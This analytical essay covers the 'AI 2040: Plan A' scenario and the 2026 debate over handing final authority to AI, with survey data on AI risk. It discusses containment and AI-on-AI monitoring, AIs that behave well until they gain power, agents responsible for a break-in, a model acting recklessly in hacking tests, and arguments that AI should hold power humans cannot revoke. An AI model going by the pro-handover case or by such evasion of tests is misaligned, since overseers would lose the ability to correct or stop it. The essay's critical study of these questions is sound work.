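In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, written by six authors led by Thomas Larsen. It describes the future they would prefer and is a recommendation, subtitled "The least bad plan we currently know of". In the story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without intervention, but the United States and China delay it until 2040.

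The writer Scott Alexander, who worked on both scenarios, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the plan assumes America makes only good decisions, while every other country follows its own interests, including by cheating. In 2029 a new American president proposes that America and China slow down together. China accepts because it has the same fears about unrest and runaway AI, and because it is losing the race and would be better off with an enforced tie.

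Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. Software is easy to hide, but the chips that train leading models are not. A few factories make them, and they sit in data centres with conspicuous power supplies. Hamamoto describes the first year of checks:

1. Companies with more than 10,000 leading chips, worth about $100 million, publicly declare what they have bought and sold. The threshold later falls to about 2,800.
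2. Analysts from many countries compare the declarations, and each side sends inspectors to the other's sites.
3. About 1% of sales remain untraced. Satellite images reveal half of those chips, and both governments offer cash and amnesty for the rest.
4. All new training stops. Existing models keep serving users, and devices in the data centres confirm that nobody is training new ones.

Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware would cost several billion dollars. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) also concludes that some AI agreements could be verified, but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons. Plan A avoids this harder problem by concentrating on data centres.

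When training resumes in 2030, the countries follow four principles: allow time for safety work, publish nearly all AI research, let other companies and countries catch up, and keep progress reversible. Publishing research makes it harder for a company to build secret loyalties into a model, but it also lets anyone running a hidden project use the discoveries. The countries therefore try to make progress depend more on adding chips than on improving algorithms, so that they can reverse it by switching off data centres, which wouldn't work once a better algorithm was widely known.

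Under a project author's assumptions, a hidden Chinese project would have about 500,000 chips, compared with some 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. According to Alexander, the hidden project would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage, which is one reason the plan allows about a decade. Other reasons are that treaties decay and training gets cheaper.

If the deal collapses, "mutually assured compute destruction" is supposed to limit the damage. China builds its new data centres in Canada and America builds its own in Mongolia, so each country's machines are within easy reach of its rival. If either country moved to seize the other's machines, the owner would destroy them first.

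### A decade of alignment work

From 2030 the countries raise the permitted level of AI together, and in 2035 they pause when it matches the best human experts in every field. They don't assume these systems are aligned. Alexander describes data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and guards who search visitors for storage devices. AIs from other companies and countries watch each system and report anything suspicious to people. Researchers also deliberately build some misaligned models to learn how they behave.

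The researchers then use AIs they cannot yet trust to produce AIs they can trust a little more. Once some systems will do honest alignment research, billions of copies work on the problem. At best, they replace today's models with a new kind of AI whose alignment, or at least corrigibility, people can prove mathematically. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that human researchers alone would probably need more than a decade, but he thinks a billion trustworthy AIs working at a hundred times human speed might need only a few years. If this work fails, the plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely.

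The containment has to survive ordinary mistakes for all that time. OpenAI's sandboxes were supposed to be cut off from the internet too. Plan A's guards would have one advantage over the testers of 2026, since nobody would be hurrying them towards a release. Using AIs from several developers should reduce the blind spots those AIs share, but would not remove them, particularly if every developer trained on the same published methods.

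### Growth without jobs

Growth in the "slowdown" is still extremely fast by any ordinary standard. The American economy grows by about 50% in 2032, and governments later hold growth to one doubling a year by limiting chips and robots. They need a common limit because small differences in growth rates compound. In Alexander's example, America grows by 150% a year and China by 100%. After ten years, the ratio of the American economy to the Chinese one would have increased by a factor of (2.5 ÷ 2)^10, or about nine.

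By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid work, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Hamamoto, who used the October edition of the scenario, reports that the employment rate falls more gradually, from 52% in 2033 to 17% in 2038. Fees for chip and robot permits fund a "citizen's dividend", which pays each American adult $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035. People elsewhere receive $1,200 and $9,000 on average in those years, which the scenario describes as "a concession to political reality". The American payment is about 38 times the foreign one in 2032 and 111 times in 2035.

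This is the rentier state of the previous section on a vast scale, since the government now gets its revenue from permits instead of taxes on its citizens' wages. Under Plan A, many companies and countries have AI of about the same quality, so no single owner can dictate terms. That protects against a monopolist, but it does less to protect citizens if their own government decides to cut the dividend.

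### What passes to AI in 2040

Alexander divides government into two layers. In 2040, AIs take over the "sovereignty layer", the final say over things such as nuclear weapons. People keep the "policy layer", so the American president and the Chinese leader still make the day-to-day decisions. But if one of them attempts a coup or orders a launch for no reason, the AI in charge of the missiles refuses. This arrangement is meant to remove the danger from misaligned people.

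More and more equipment and institutions follow until, in Hamamoto's account, people could no longer shut everything down if they wanted to. This ends control as defined at the start, because people can still decide much of what the AIs do but can no longer stop them. Plan A therefore begins with AI helping people and ends with AI holding final authority while letting people govern much of their own affairs.

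Before this transfer, people must be "very certain that AIs are fully aligned", and that certainty might come from a proof or from years of experiments and monitoring. The AIs they are judging are roughly at the level of the best human experts. Ensuring that a superintelligence is safe is harder, and by then that task falls largely to the AIs. In the story, they start working toward superintelligence soon after the transfer, though Alexander writes that if they asked to wait until 2100, people should let them. People would therefore have to be certain about the AIs' behaviour and about their judgment of their successors.

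### The authors' own odds

The table below compares Plan A with other American policies. The middle columns give co-author Eli Lifland's estimates for four plans, assuming somebody attempts each one starting in early 2029. The last column gives the range of five authors' estimates of how likely the plan is to happen. Hamamoto reports all of these estimates.

| Plan | Avoids a takeover by misaligned AI | Leads to a great future | Actually happens |
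|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China and use the lead for safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C: the leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Even by the most hopeful estimate, Plan A has only a 15% chance of happening. With a 42% chance that it would then lead to a great future, the chance of both is about 6%. These are rough guesses, and Lifland says the recommendation does not depend on the exact values. In his interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo estimated a 15% risk of total catastrophe even under Plan A and compared it to playing Russian roulette with everyone. He told Axios' *First look* that it was still good to recommend the right thing, even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen.

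### Objections to the story

A consultant whom the project had paid to criticise drafts published three remaining objections at the launch. One was selective optimism. The story mixes recommendation with forecast, so readers cannot tell what the authors want from what they merely think realistic. This problem is worst in the handover. Alignment has become a science in the 2038 chapter, people begin to trust AIs in 2039, and they hand over control in 2040. Ordinary people could hardly understand such a change in two years, let alone consent to it, and the consultant wanted the authors to remove all dates after the deal. The authors say that the deal is their recommendation and its effects are their predictions. That doesn't settle whether they recommend the handover, because it is both an effect of the deal and something people would have to choose.

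The consultant also thought the authors assumed too readily that there would be a race with China. The American and Chinese governments may both become cautious because AI threatens their power at home, and constant talk of a race could help cause one. The authors have moved some way towards this view. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which they published in August, proposes domestic regulation, and Kokotajlo now thinks America should regulate first and then invite China to match it.

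The remaining objection was that AI's effects on the world have lagged far behind its test scores, and that the authors did not explain why this should change. Kokotajlo denied that they had accepted a sudden take-off uncritically. He pointed to his record of published forecasts and argued that AI's use in AI research is itself an effect on the world, perhaps the most important one.

Séb Krier, who writes on AI policy, complained that the plan fixes too much in advance and leaves too little room for trial and error. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, Larsen and a colleague answer that the opposite is true, because the slowdown gives people time to learn by trying. One commenter attributed most of the dispute to a prior disagreement about whether superintelligence is real. That seems right, since someone who expects AI to remain an ordinary technology would see little reason for a decade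 of inspections and permits.

Hamamoto quotes James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, who doubts that there is any realistic scenario with 50% growth in one year "that isn't really science fantasy". Plan A acknowledges that its economic figures are uncertain. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, finds the figures too optimistic but thinks the plan would survive much smaller effects. Smaller effects would reduce the dividend but would not prevent inspectors from counting chips.

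### Destroying the chip factories instead

A more damaging objection is that the deal might fail late. The world keeps building chips during the slowdown, so a renewed race would start with far more of them. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates that runaway AI improvement would go 25 times faster after a collapse in 2033 and about 600 times faster after one in 2040. A process that would have taken a year would then take two weeks in the first case and less than a day in the second. The proposed answer is to destroy compute, which has to work within that time.

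One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement therefore asked why the two governments shouldn't dismantle the supply of chips. They could destroy the factories, the lithography machines that print the chips and the equipment that makes those machines, and disperse the engineers. If the deal then collapsed, rivals would need an estimated 10 to 20 years to rebuild, which would give diplomats time to negotiate another. The reader also thought governments would be better at guarding physical objects than at judging research. For example, if an Indian company published a method that made its model a little smoother to use and perhaps a little cleverer, everyone would have copied it by the time a small American agency worked out whether it broke the rules.

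An author replied that the proposal was "plausibly as good or better than Plan A, not sure", but worried that a hidden store of 100,000 chips, which would matter little in a world with billions, might be decisive in a world with almost none. The reader answered that chips wear out after about five years, that spies would probably find the project, and that governments willing to blow up their own factories would also bomb a secret one. The authors have sympathy for a long shutdown in general, which they call Plan S, but expect such a deal to break down within a decade or so, with less alignment work done. The choice between the plans depends mostly on how long a ban would last, and neither side has evidence that settles this.

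Some supporters of a long ban would use the time to enhance human intelligence, hoping that smarter people would handle superintelligence better. One author replied that substantially raising the whole population's intelligence would take at least forty years, and that many of those racing to build superintelligence already have very high IQs.

### How much a detailed story is worth

Adding detail to a scenario makes it easier to picture but less likely to happen. Suppose a good outcome requires five things: the two governments sign a deal, inspectors find nearly all the chips, dangerous training continues to need large data centres, the deal lasts until 2040, and researchers solve alignment. If each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.8^5, or about 33%.

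Readers tend to find detailed scenarios more likely, although adding detail can't raise a scenario's probability. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations. The second group gave the higher probability, even though its scenario was a special case of the first group's.

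This is a reason to distrust the feeling, which comes from being able to follow Plan A year by year, that it could happen. It is a weaker objection to the plan itself, which does not need every event in the story to happen. Zvi adds that unlikely things do happen, so a scenario with no unlikely events would be even less probable.

A detailed story is more useful for finding out which events the outcome depends on, because a reader can remove one and see what else fails. If nobody builds flying cars, nothing important changes. The story also has reliable lie detectors arrive in 2037. When a reader asked whether they mattered, an author replied that they were not essential to the case for Plan A. But another reply from the project cites them as one reason for confidence in 2040 that nobody is running a hidden project, while adding that people would very likely find a large one anyway. Without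 this much detail, a reader could not notice that an invention that seems incidental supports part of the handover.

Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast* lists four assumptions the plan depends on: America and China can cooperate despite severe mistrust, hardware checks work, alignment research benefits from slowly improving AI, and leading AI will keep needing a lot of hardware. The last assumption can fail even if nobody breaks the deal. Suppose a dangerous system needs 100 million chips in 2030. If better algorithms halve that number every year, it will need about 98,000 in 2040, which inspectors might still find. If they cut it to a third every year, it will need about 1,700, fewer than the smallest holding that companies had to declare in the first year of the deal.

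## The argument over handing control to a trusted AI

Plan A ends with people giving AIs the final say, once they are very certain of those AIs. In the autumn of 2026, people argued publicly over whether that ending is desirable. Scott Alexander defended the idea in October in his essay "Against Against Handover". Critics answered in November, and by the end of that month leaders of several AI companies had said they opposed it. The two sides disagree about whether people should keep final authority even if alignment works and some AI really does want what is good for people.

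### Delegation, transfer and drift

A handover is a deliberate transfer of final authority over society's direction, but people in this dispute also use the word more loosely. A grid company's board could delegate dispatching to an AI and keep enough staff to take the work back, which would make the decision reversible. The board could also rewrite the company's charter so that no later board may ever overrule the AI, which would be an irreversible transfer. Or it could decide nothing and let the dispatchers retire until nobody can run the grid. Authority would then have drifted to the AI, even though the charter still gave it to the board.

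Some of the usual arguments for a handover support only delegation. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report on the dispute, describes the argument that people should drive much less once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. That seems right, but a city that allows self-driving cars can still change its traffic laws next year. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes a similar objection to the phrase "some decision-making power", since anyone who uses an AI to write software has already given it some.

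### The case for a handover

Alexander separates two ideas that critics tend to lump together, as Michael Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: 'Handoverism'. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?* Successionism holds that AI should succeed humans as rulers of the Earth, even at the expense of human interests, and almost everyone in AI safety rejects it. Handoverism puts human interests first but holds that aligned AIs in positions of control may serve them best. Alexander finds this plausible. In steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

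1. A government is good to the extent that it serves people's interests.
2. A fully aligned AI, far more capable than any person, would serve those interests better than people could.
3. People can establish that a particular AI is fully aligned.
4. So they should let that AI govern.

The first step of the argument treats the state as a service provider. On this view, people owe their government no more loyalty than they owe an electricity company, and should switch when a better one is available. But a customer who dislikes the new electricity company can switch back, while people who hand control to an AI may be unable to reclaim it.

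Alexander gives five versions of a handover, which Parekh lists in order of how far they depart from human rule. The first four have names taken from politics and religion, and the table shows what those names suggest.

| Version | What the name suggests | What people would still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Kemalist AI | Turkey's army saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's principles and forced out several elected governments. An AI would step in only when politicians broke basic rules. | Nearly everything, within those rules |
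| President Claude | An AI holds the highest office in a state that otherwise keeps its form. | Laws, and perhaps the next election |
| Parliament of Angels | Many benevolent AIs debate and vote. | Perhaps whom each AI represents |
| Night Watchman | In political theory, a night-watchman state protects people from force, theft and fraud and does little else. An AI would do the same. | How to live, as long as they harm nobody |
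| God | One AI does whatever it thinks best. | Whatever the AI leaves to them |

Alexander is explicit about the last. If people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. He suggests prompting it with "please arrange the world as you see fit". In *Handing over humanity*, the scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) takes this to be the version he favours.

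An AI with narrow powers can still be harder to remove than one with broad powers. If an AI president leaves at the end of a fixed term, people have only delegated power to it. A Kemalist AI, whose purpose is to overrule people who attack the basic rules, would interfere far less, but voters could not dismiss it because doing so might count as an attack. The AIs that control the missiles at the end of *AI 2040* come close to being Kemalist AIs.

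Alexander's argument is about where people should end up, not how fast they should get there. He still supports a global pause, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*.

### Self-government with worse results

Teslo had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when she published her essay. Someone who builds AI at a large company had casually told her that he didn't want humans to lose power permanently, but could see no other outcome once superintelligence existed. He thought it much better than everyone dying. She objects that even if this goes well, people would be kept comfortable in a civilisation they no longer direct. She cannot see what democracy would mean there, or how people would remain useful to one another.

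This objection is to the first step. Teslo thinks results are not all that matters, because people also have an interest in governing themselves. John Stuart Mill made the same argument in 1861 against the popular saying that a good despot, if one could be guaranteed, would be the best ruler. He pointed out that the despot would have to be all-seeing as well as good, with "superhuman mental activity". He then supposed that such a ruler existed and asked, "What sort of human beings can be formed under such a regimen?" He expected passive people, who would lose the ability to think about public affairs because their thoughts would change nothing.

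Mill's worry is partly about results, so one could reply, as Alexander might, that a truly benevolent AI would know that people need to decide things and would leave them plenty to decide. But if the AI could cancel any of those decisions, they would be like a child's choice of games. Some people also object on grounds that don't depend on results. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, told Axios that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents."

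Self-government may be worth keeping even if it produces worse results than AI rule, but it is unclear how much worse they can be. Most people think doctors should respect a patient's decision to refuse treatment that would save her life. But voters' bad choices can also kill people who voted the other way. If human rule really led to a million deaths a year that AI rule would prevent, it would be hard to justify those deaths to the people who would die by appealing to self-determination.

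But the gap is probably much smaller than that, because people can have most of the benefits of a capable AI without obeying it. An AI can design drugs, predict famines and draft treaties while people keep the right to say no. Giving the AI final authority adds something only when people would hear good advice and reject it. That does happen, and wars may be the worst cases, but preventing such mistakes is a small part of what enthusiasts promise from superintelligence. A fair comparison of AI rule with human rule would also give the human rulers AI advisers.

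### Consent given once

Teslo also asks where most of humanity would consent to such a regime. A worldwide referendum is the obvious answer, but even if 99% of eight billion people voted yes, 80 million would have voted no. People who lose an election can usually accept the result because they may win the next one, but those who voted against an irreversible transfer would have no later vote to win.

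Future generations have no vote. Thomas Jefferson thought this was a problem even for ordinary constitutions. Using mortality tables, he calculated in 1789 that each constitution should expire after 19 years, because by then most people alive would never have agreed to it. Mill thought a person could not validly sell himself into slavery, because the principle of freedom cannot require that he should be "free not to be free". If one person can't bind himself for life, it is difficult to see how a majority could bind everyone's descendants for ever.

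Supporters of a handover can answer that refusing one also binds future generations. A human government that starts a nuclear war gives them no choice either, and nobody alive today consented to the state they were born in. That is true, but people born into a state can reform it, and many have done so.

A renewable mandate, under which the AI would govern for 20 years and then stop unless people voted to continue, might meet the objection. Someone who trusts an AI enough to give it power for ever should also trust it to give the power back, so permanence adds little if the AI is as good as promised. Permanence does protect against people, who might use a vote to restore a dictator or start a war, and *AI 2040* makes its transfer final for this reason. The case for permanence therefore rests mainly on distrust of voters. Even a renewable mandate would need some people who could still run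 a government after 20 years without practice, for the same reason that the grid company needs its dispatchers.

The journalist Garrison Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, argues that a legitimate process of consent would start with a vote on whether to build the AI. Anthropic once asked roughly 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles it gives its model Claude. Lovely replies that companies ask people how they would adjust the machine but never whether it should exist.

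### Knowing that the ruler is good

The argument depends mostly on its third step. Alexander's condition is that people determine to their own satisfaction that an AI is aligned, and Teslo doubts that anyone could.

Suppose the future is worth 100 under human government, 110 under a benevolent AI and 0 under an AI that only seems benevolent. Handing over control then has the higher expected value only if people are more than 91% sure (100 ÷ 110) that the AI is benevolent. If a benevolent AI would make the future worth 200, the threshold falls to 50%. People who expect enormous gains can therefore talk themselves into accepting weak evidence that an AI is benevolent. The calculation also implies that a large enough gain would justify risking everyone's lives on a coin toss, which most people would rightly refuse to do.

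Russell's word "forever" gives supporters a better argument. If human government carries a constant one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe each year, the cumulative risk passes 5% after about 51 years. Over any longer period, handing over to an AI with a 5% chance of being false would be safer, provided that the AI carried no yearly risk. It almost certainly would carry some, since it would have to repair itself, build successors and deal with unforeseen situations. If its yearly risk were also one in a thousand, the handover would never make up for the initial 5%.

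Waiting is safer on the same numbers. If a year of tests would expose one false AI in five, the chance that an AI which passes is false drops from 5% to about 4%. That drop of about one percentage point is ten times the risk of remaining under human government for the year. On safety alone, people should keep testing until another year of tests would remove less risk than another year of human government would add.

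All this assumes that untrustworthy AIs sometimes fail the tests. An AI that wanted power would have reason to behave well until it got it, and one clever enough to recognise the tests would pass them all. Tests can also miss dangerous behaviour that has no such motive. Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal how recklessly Mythos 5 would behave during its hacking tests. Nor can a test show what an AI would do once no one could stop it, because people can still stop it during the test. *AI 2040* expresses hope for a mathematical proof instead, but that would first need an exact definition of what is good for people.

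### No single will to obey

Jack Despain Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, denies that any such definition exists. Some alignment theorists hope that an AI could work out people's coherent extrapolated volition, meaning what they would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Zhou thinks nobody has one. He describes each person and each group as a coalition of wills that struggle for control, often productively. He argues that no settlement lets all of them win, so "a permanent peace means permanent losers". He thinks the losers would be right to resist, and writes of himself, "*I do not consent.*"

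Zhou infers that perfect alignment is impossible. He may be right, but a handover only needs an AI that rules better than people do, which is a lower standard. Human governments also have inconsistent aims and create losers. Under a single AI ruler, however, the losers could never form a new coalition and win. Suppose a country divides 60 to 40 over whether to spend on cities or countryside. Elections may let each side govern in turn as a few voters change their minds. A permanent ruler that picked the best average policy would treat the 40% better than a hostile majority would, but they would have no election to win.

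This counts heavily against the God version but less against the Night Watchman, which would not take sides between cities and countryside. The Night Watchman would still have to decide what counts as harm, and people disagree about that in cases like abortion and the treatment of animals. Parekh would avoid a single ruler by having billions of AIs work for eight billion people, so that many people's wishes would still shape what happens. But competition between those people could still push them to hand more and more decisions to their machines, as in the argument about gradual disempowerment.

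Most of Zhou's own examples are about gradual drift. He sees Claude's phrases in conference slides, emails and articles from respected institutions, and fears that millions of people will come to mistake the same voice for their own. Nobody voted for this change, and anyone could stop taking part at any time by doing their own writing.

### Belief in inevitability

Dean Ball (2026), who heads a small OpenAI team that studies the long-term future, calls the belief that AI will eventually rule *The Silent Consensus*. His essay of that name, which gives his own views and not the company's, grew out of a lecture at Harvard in October. In the Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball says that people in the industry do not agree that the outcome is good, and that "it is consensus because people share the intuition that it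 is inevitable."

The intuition rests on the same competitive pressure as the argument about gradual disempowerment. That pressure leads to drift, but even if it made a transfer of control inevitable, that would be no reason to want one. The intuition may also be self-fulfilling, because people who think resistance is useless don't resist. Teslo met some such people in San Francisco who feel unable to stop by themselves and want an outside force to stop them.

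Ball's evidence against inevitability comes from the labour market. He says that if you had told a believer five or ten years ago what AI can do today, they would have predicted far more unemployment than there is. This is a fair point about believers' record as forecasters, but it is weaker evidence about the future, because adoption may lag behind ability and today's systems still need people for much of their work. Ball concedes that he could be wrong. If companies run entirely by AI began to beat human competitors, he says, many basic tenets of liberalism might "have to go out the window".

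An OpenAI employee who posts as roon offers evidence on the other side. Mowshowitz quotes roon as saying that a handoff is easy to oppose in principle, but that betting on machines has been the best predictor of an organisation's success for decades, and that organisations end up giving more of themselves to machines whatever their original goals. This is an industry insider's impression, not a measurement, but it describes the mechanism that Ball would have to block. In *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026), he asks how to restructure a free society so that individuals keep their rights and agency. He opens with James Madison's doubt that "parchment barriers" can hold back power, which applies equally to a charter that names a board of directors as the final authority.

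### Mowshowitz's dilemma and Barak's reply

Mowshowitz thinks that every alternative to a handover he has seen either involves something worse or would quickly fail. For example, a small group commanding obedient superintelligences might be worse, and an agreement to keep humans in charge might fail because each party gains by letting its AIs decide a little faster. He knows of only one plan that avoids a handover and isn't at least as doomed, which is not to build superintelligence. He says most company leaders know that people don't want a handover, but offer only vague talk of democracy as an alternative.

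The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who has worked on alignment at OpenAI, believes people can and should keep control. By Mowshowitz's account, Barak would use AI to monitor and control other AI. Aligned systems would stay ahead of misaligned ones and use their lead to keep the misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. Barak adds that this plan will fail on the present path, where people would quickly lose control. The plan needs a limit on how fast AI improves, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

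The pace of AI improvement matters because people take time to notice things. OpenAI needed nine days after the first break-in at Hugging Face to learn that its agents were responsible. If the ability of AI systems doubled every year, they would improve by less than 2% in nine days, and what people knew about them would still be roughly true. If their ability doubled every nine days, the current systems would be twice as capable as the ones people were investigating.

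Mowshowitz praises Barak's post but also takes it as proof that there is no plan beyond hope and gradual improvement of today's methods. Both expect the present path to end badly and think the speed has to change, but they differ over whether a slower path leads anywhere stable. Barak's aligned AIs would guard people against other AIs, so people would rely on them. Whether that counts as human control depends on whether people could dismiss the guards without being overrun. If they couldn't, they would have drifted into something like Alexander's Night Watchman.

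### Mothers and successors

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has given up on keeping superintelligence submissive. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he argued that machines much cleverer than people would find ways around any attempt to dominate them. The only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. So he proposed that developers build something like maternal instincts into AI, though he admitted he didn't know how.

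A baby influences its mother a great deal by crying, but it has no control over her in the sense used here, because it cannot correct her judgment or dismiss her. Hinton's proposal therefore amounts to rule by a benevolent AI, with maternal instinct as the reason to expect benevolence. That reason is weaker than it sounds. Evolution produced maternal care over millions of years among animals that share genes with their young, and developers have no comparable process. Mothers also favour their own children, so an AI with similar instincts might care for one company's customers and neglect everyone else. And a good mother raises her child to manage without her, whereas people would never catch up with a superintelligence. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed with Hinton at the time and said AI should preserve human dignity and agency.

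A few people go further and think it would be good if AI replaced humanity. "The Silicon Man", an essay by Ginevra Lily Davis that Teslo discusses, proposes that humans exist to create their successors. Davis calls humanity a "bootloader", the short program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system. Elon Musk has used the same word, describing superintelligence spreading to the stars as a great success for a "biological bootloader". Parekh considers Musk more resigned to this than pleased by it, since in 2015 Musk feared that people would become the machines' pet Labradors.

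The view assumes that the value of the future depends on its minds, whatever their species, and that machines could have better minds. Many philosophers would accept the first premise. The second is unproven, most importantly because nobody knows whether any AI feels anything, and a galaxy of machines that felt nothing would be good for no one. Even if both premises were true, they wouldn't justify removing existing minds to make way for better ones, because, as Buchanan argued about enhanced humans, a cleverer being has no stronger right to life than a duller one. Zhou compares people who put humanity first with parents who put their children first, and thinks both are right.

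### What Anthropic's leaders have said

On 25 November, Mills reported that a consensus had developed among some employees at Anthropic that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. The company's spokesperson answered that Dario Amodei had often argued publicly for human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, has also disavowed the view that Ball describes.

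Mills also cites a slide that came out in a lawsuit and describes Anthropic's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Zhou and Mowshowitz date it to 2023. Mowshowitz doubts that it went through full corporate approval and points out that the words aren't Amodei's. Most of Amodei's own remarks on record concern delegation.

| Date | Amodei's position | What it would hand over |
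|---|---|---|
| 2024 | In one possible future economy, AIs distribute resources by what they think worth rewarding in people, perhaps on the basis of human values | Part of government, as speculation |
| November 2024 | AI systems will lead research projects and give orders to people | Work |
| February 2026 | In "life-critical, safety-critical cases", people will want to turn decisions over to AI | Particular decisions |
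| February 2026 | Democracies may need fully autonomous weapons if their enemies deploy them first | Decisions to kill, which may be hard to take back during a war |
| November 2026 | AI should not govern people | Tasks, with possible limits |

Amodei has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. He rejected the Axios report on the day it appeared. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports his view that no gain in efficiency or security justifies giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, adds that he wants AI to remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO怒斥“让AI接管人类意志”说法荒谬，顺手讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026), his reason is that the argument against autocracy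 applies word for word to government by AI.

In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Connor Williams (2026) argues that Amodei's support for a handover is a reasonable inference from his writing and from much more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Williams also calls the view mainstream in effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good that has greatly influenced Anthropic. According to Parekh, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown did say in a 2025 interview that he expected a "handoff". But that is poor evidence of what Amodei wants, and Brown may expect a handoff without wanting one. Mowshowitz looked for contradictions and found that Amodei's denial matches his other public statements.

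The record therefore shows that he would delegate a great deal, but not that he wants an irreversible transfer. The 2024 passage about the economy comes closest to showing that, and he never explained it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) observes that his denial did not address his earlier remarks. He was also vague about who should have authority over the technology. When CBS asked him in September whether he would give it up to the government, he first said he would give it to the right combination of governments. He then softened this to "some kind of oversight, some kind of joint governance", which might take years.

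His rivals were no more specific. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Amodei called such statements "vibes-based" positioning by companies whose products automate just as much as his. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with Amodei. All of these executives had a commercial interest. Anthropic had gone public the week before, and Mowshowitz suspects that the "top AI executives" in the Axios report were largely repeating a line from OpenAI.

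Amodei seems to be right about the comparison of products, but it weakens his own denial as much as his rivals' slogans. A company can sincerely oppose handing control to AI and still drift toward it. Amodei would draw the line at recursive self-improvement, where AI builds better AI without human intervention, and Anthropic said in November that it would be unsafe to let Claude build the next frontier model without substantial human oversight and understanding. Yet Claude had already written more than 90% of the company's code by September. Apollo Research wants governments to require AI companies to report how much of this work they have automated, which would let outsiders track the drift without judging anyone's sincerity.

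## What researchers and the public expect and want

A fairly small group of executives, researchers and writers has argued publicly over a handover. Pollsters and forecasting groups have asked thousands of other people where AI is heading and who should control it. The answers vary widely, partly because people disagree and partly because the questions differ.

### The control question of 2023

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 researchers took part, 15% of those contacted. Each received one of three questions, chosen at random, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed only in the cause or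 the time limit.

| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

A disaster caused by people's inability to control AI is one kind of disaster caused by AI, so it can't be more likely than all kinds together. Yet the median estimate for it was twice as high. No respondent saw both questions, but random samples of the same researchers should have given consistent answers. The 2022 survey produced the same two medians. The means are closer, 3.2 points apart, but chance would rarely produce even that gap in groups of this size. Naming a cause probably makes a disaster easier to imagine, as mentioning the invasion of Poland did in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. The 10% median is therefore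 poor evidence that researchers consider control the main danger.

The question is also about how likely losing control is to end in extinction or something as bad, not how likely people are to lose control. Researchers who expect benevolent machines to run everything have to decide for themselves whether that counts as "disempowerment".

Grace and colleagues showed some survey respondents Russell's argument about machines with badly specified objectives. Of these respondents, 54% called the problem very important or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. They did not generally think it was more valuable to work on at the time.

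The sample may have overrepresented worried researchers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read the questions and declined to take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his complaint that many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey replies that the invitation didn't mention risk, that about 95% of those who started reached the end, and that people who had hardly thought about the subject also gave a median of 5%. This is a good answer to the charge of a skewed sample, but a weaker one to Dietterich's objection that the questions themselves promote the idea of an existential threat. And since only 15% replied, the researchers known to have given 5% or more may be as few as 8% of those contacted. Extending the results to everyone contacted requires assuming that those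 who didn't reply think like those who did.

A self-selected audience can give very different results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending a discussion at Harvard gave a median answer between 40% and 60% to a nearly identical question.

### Forecasting panels

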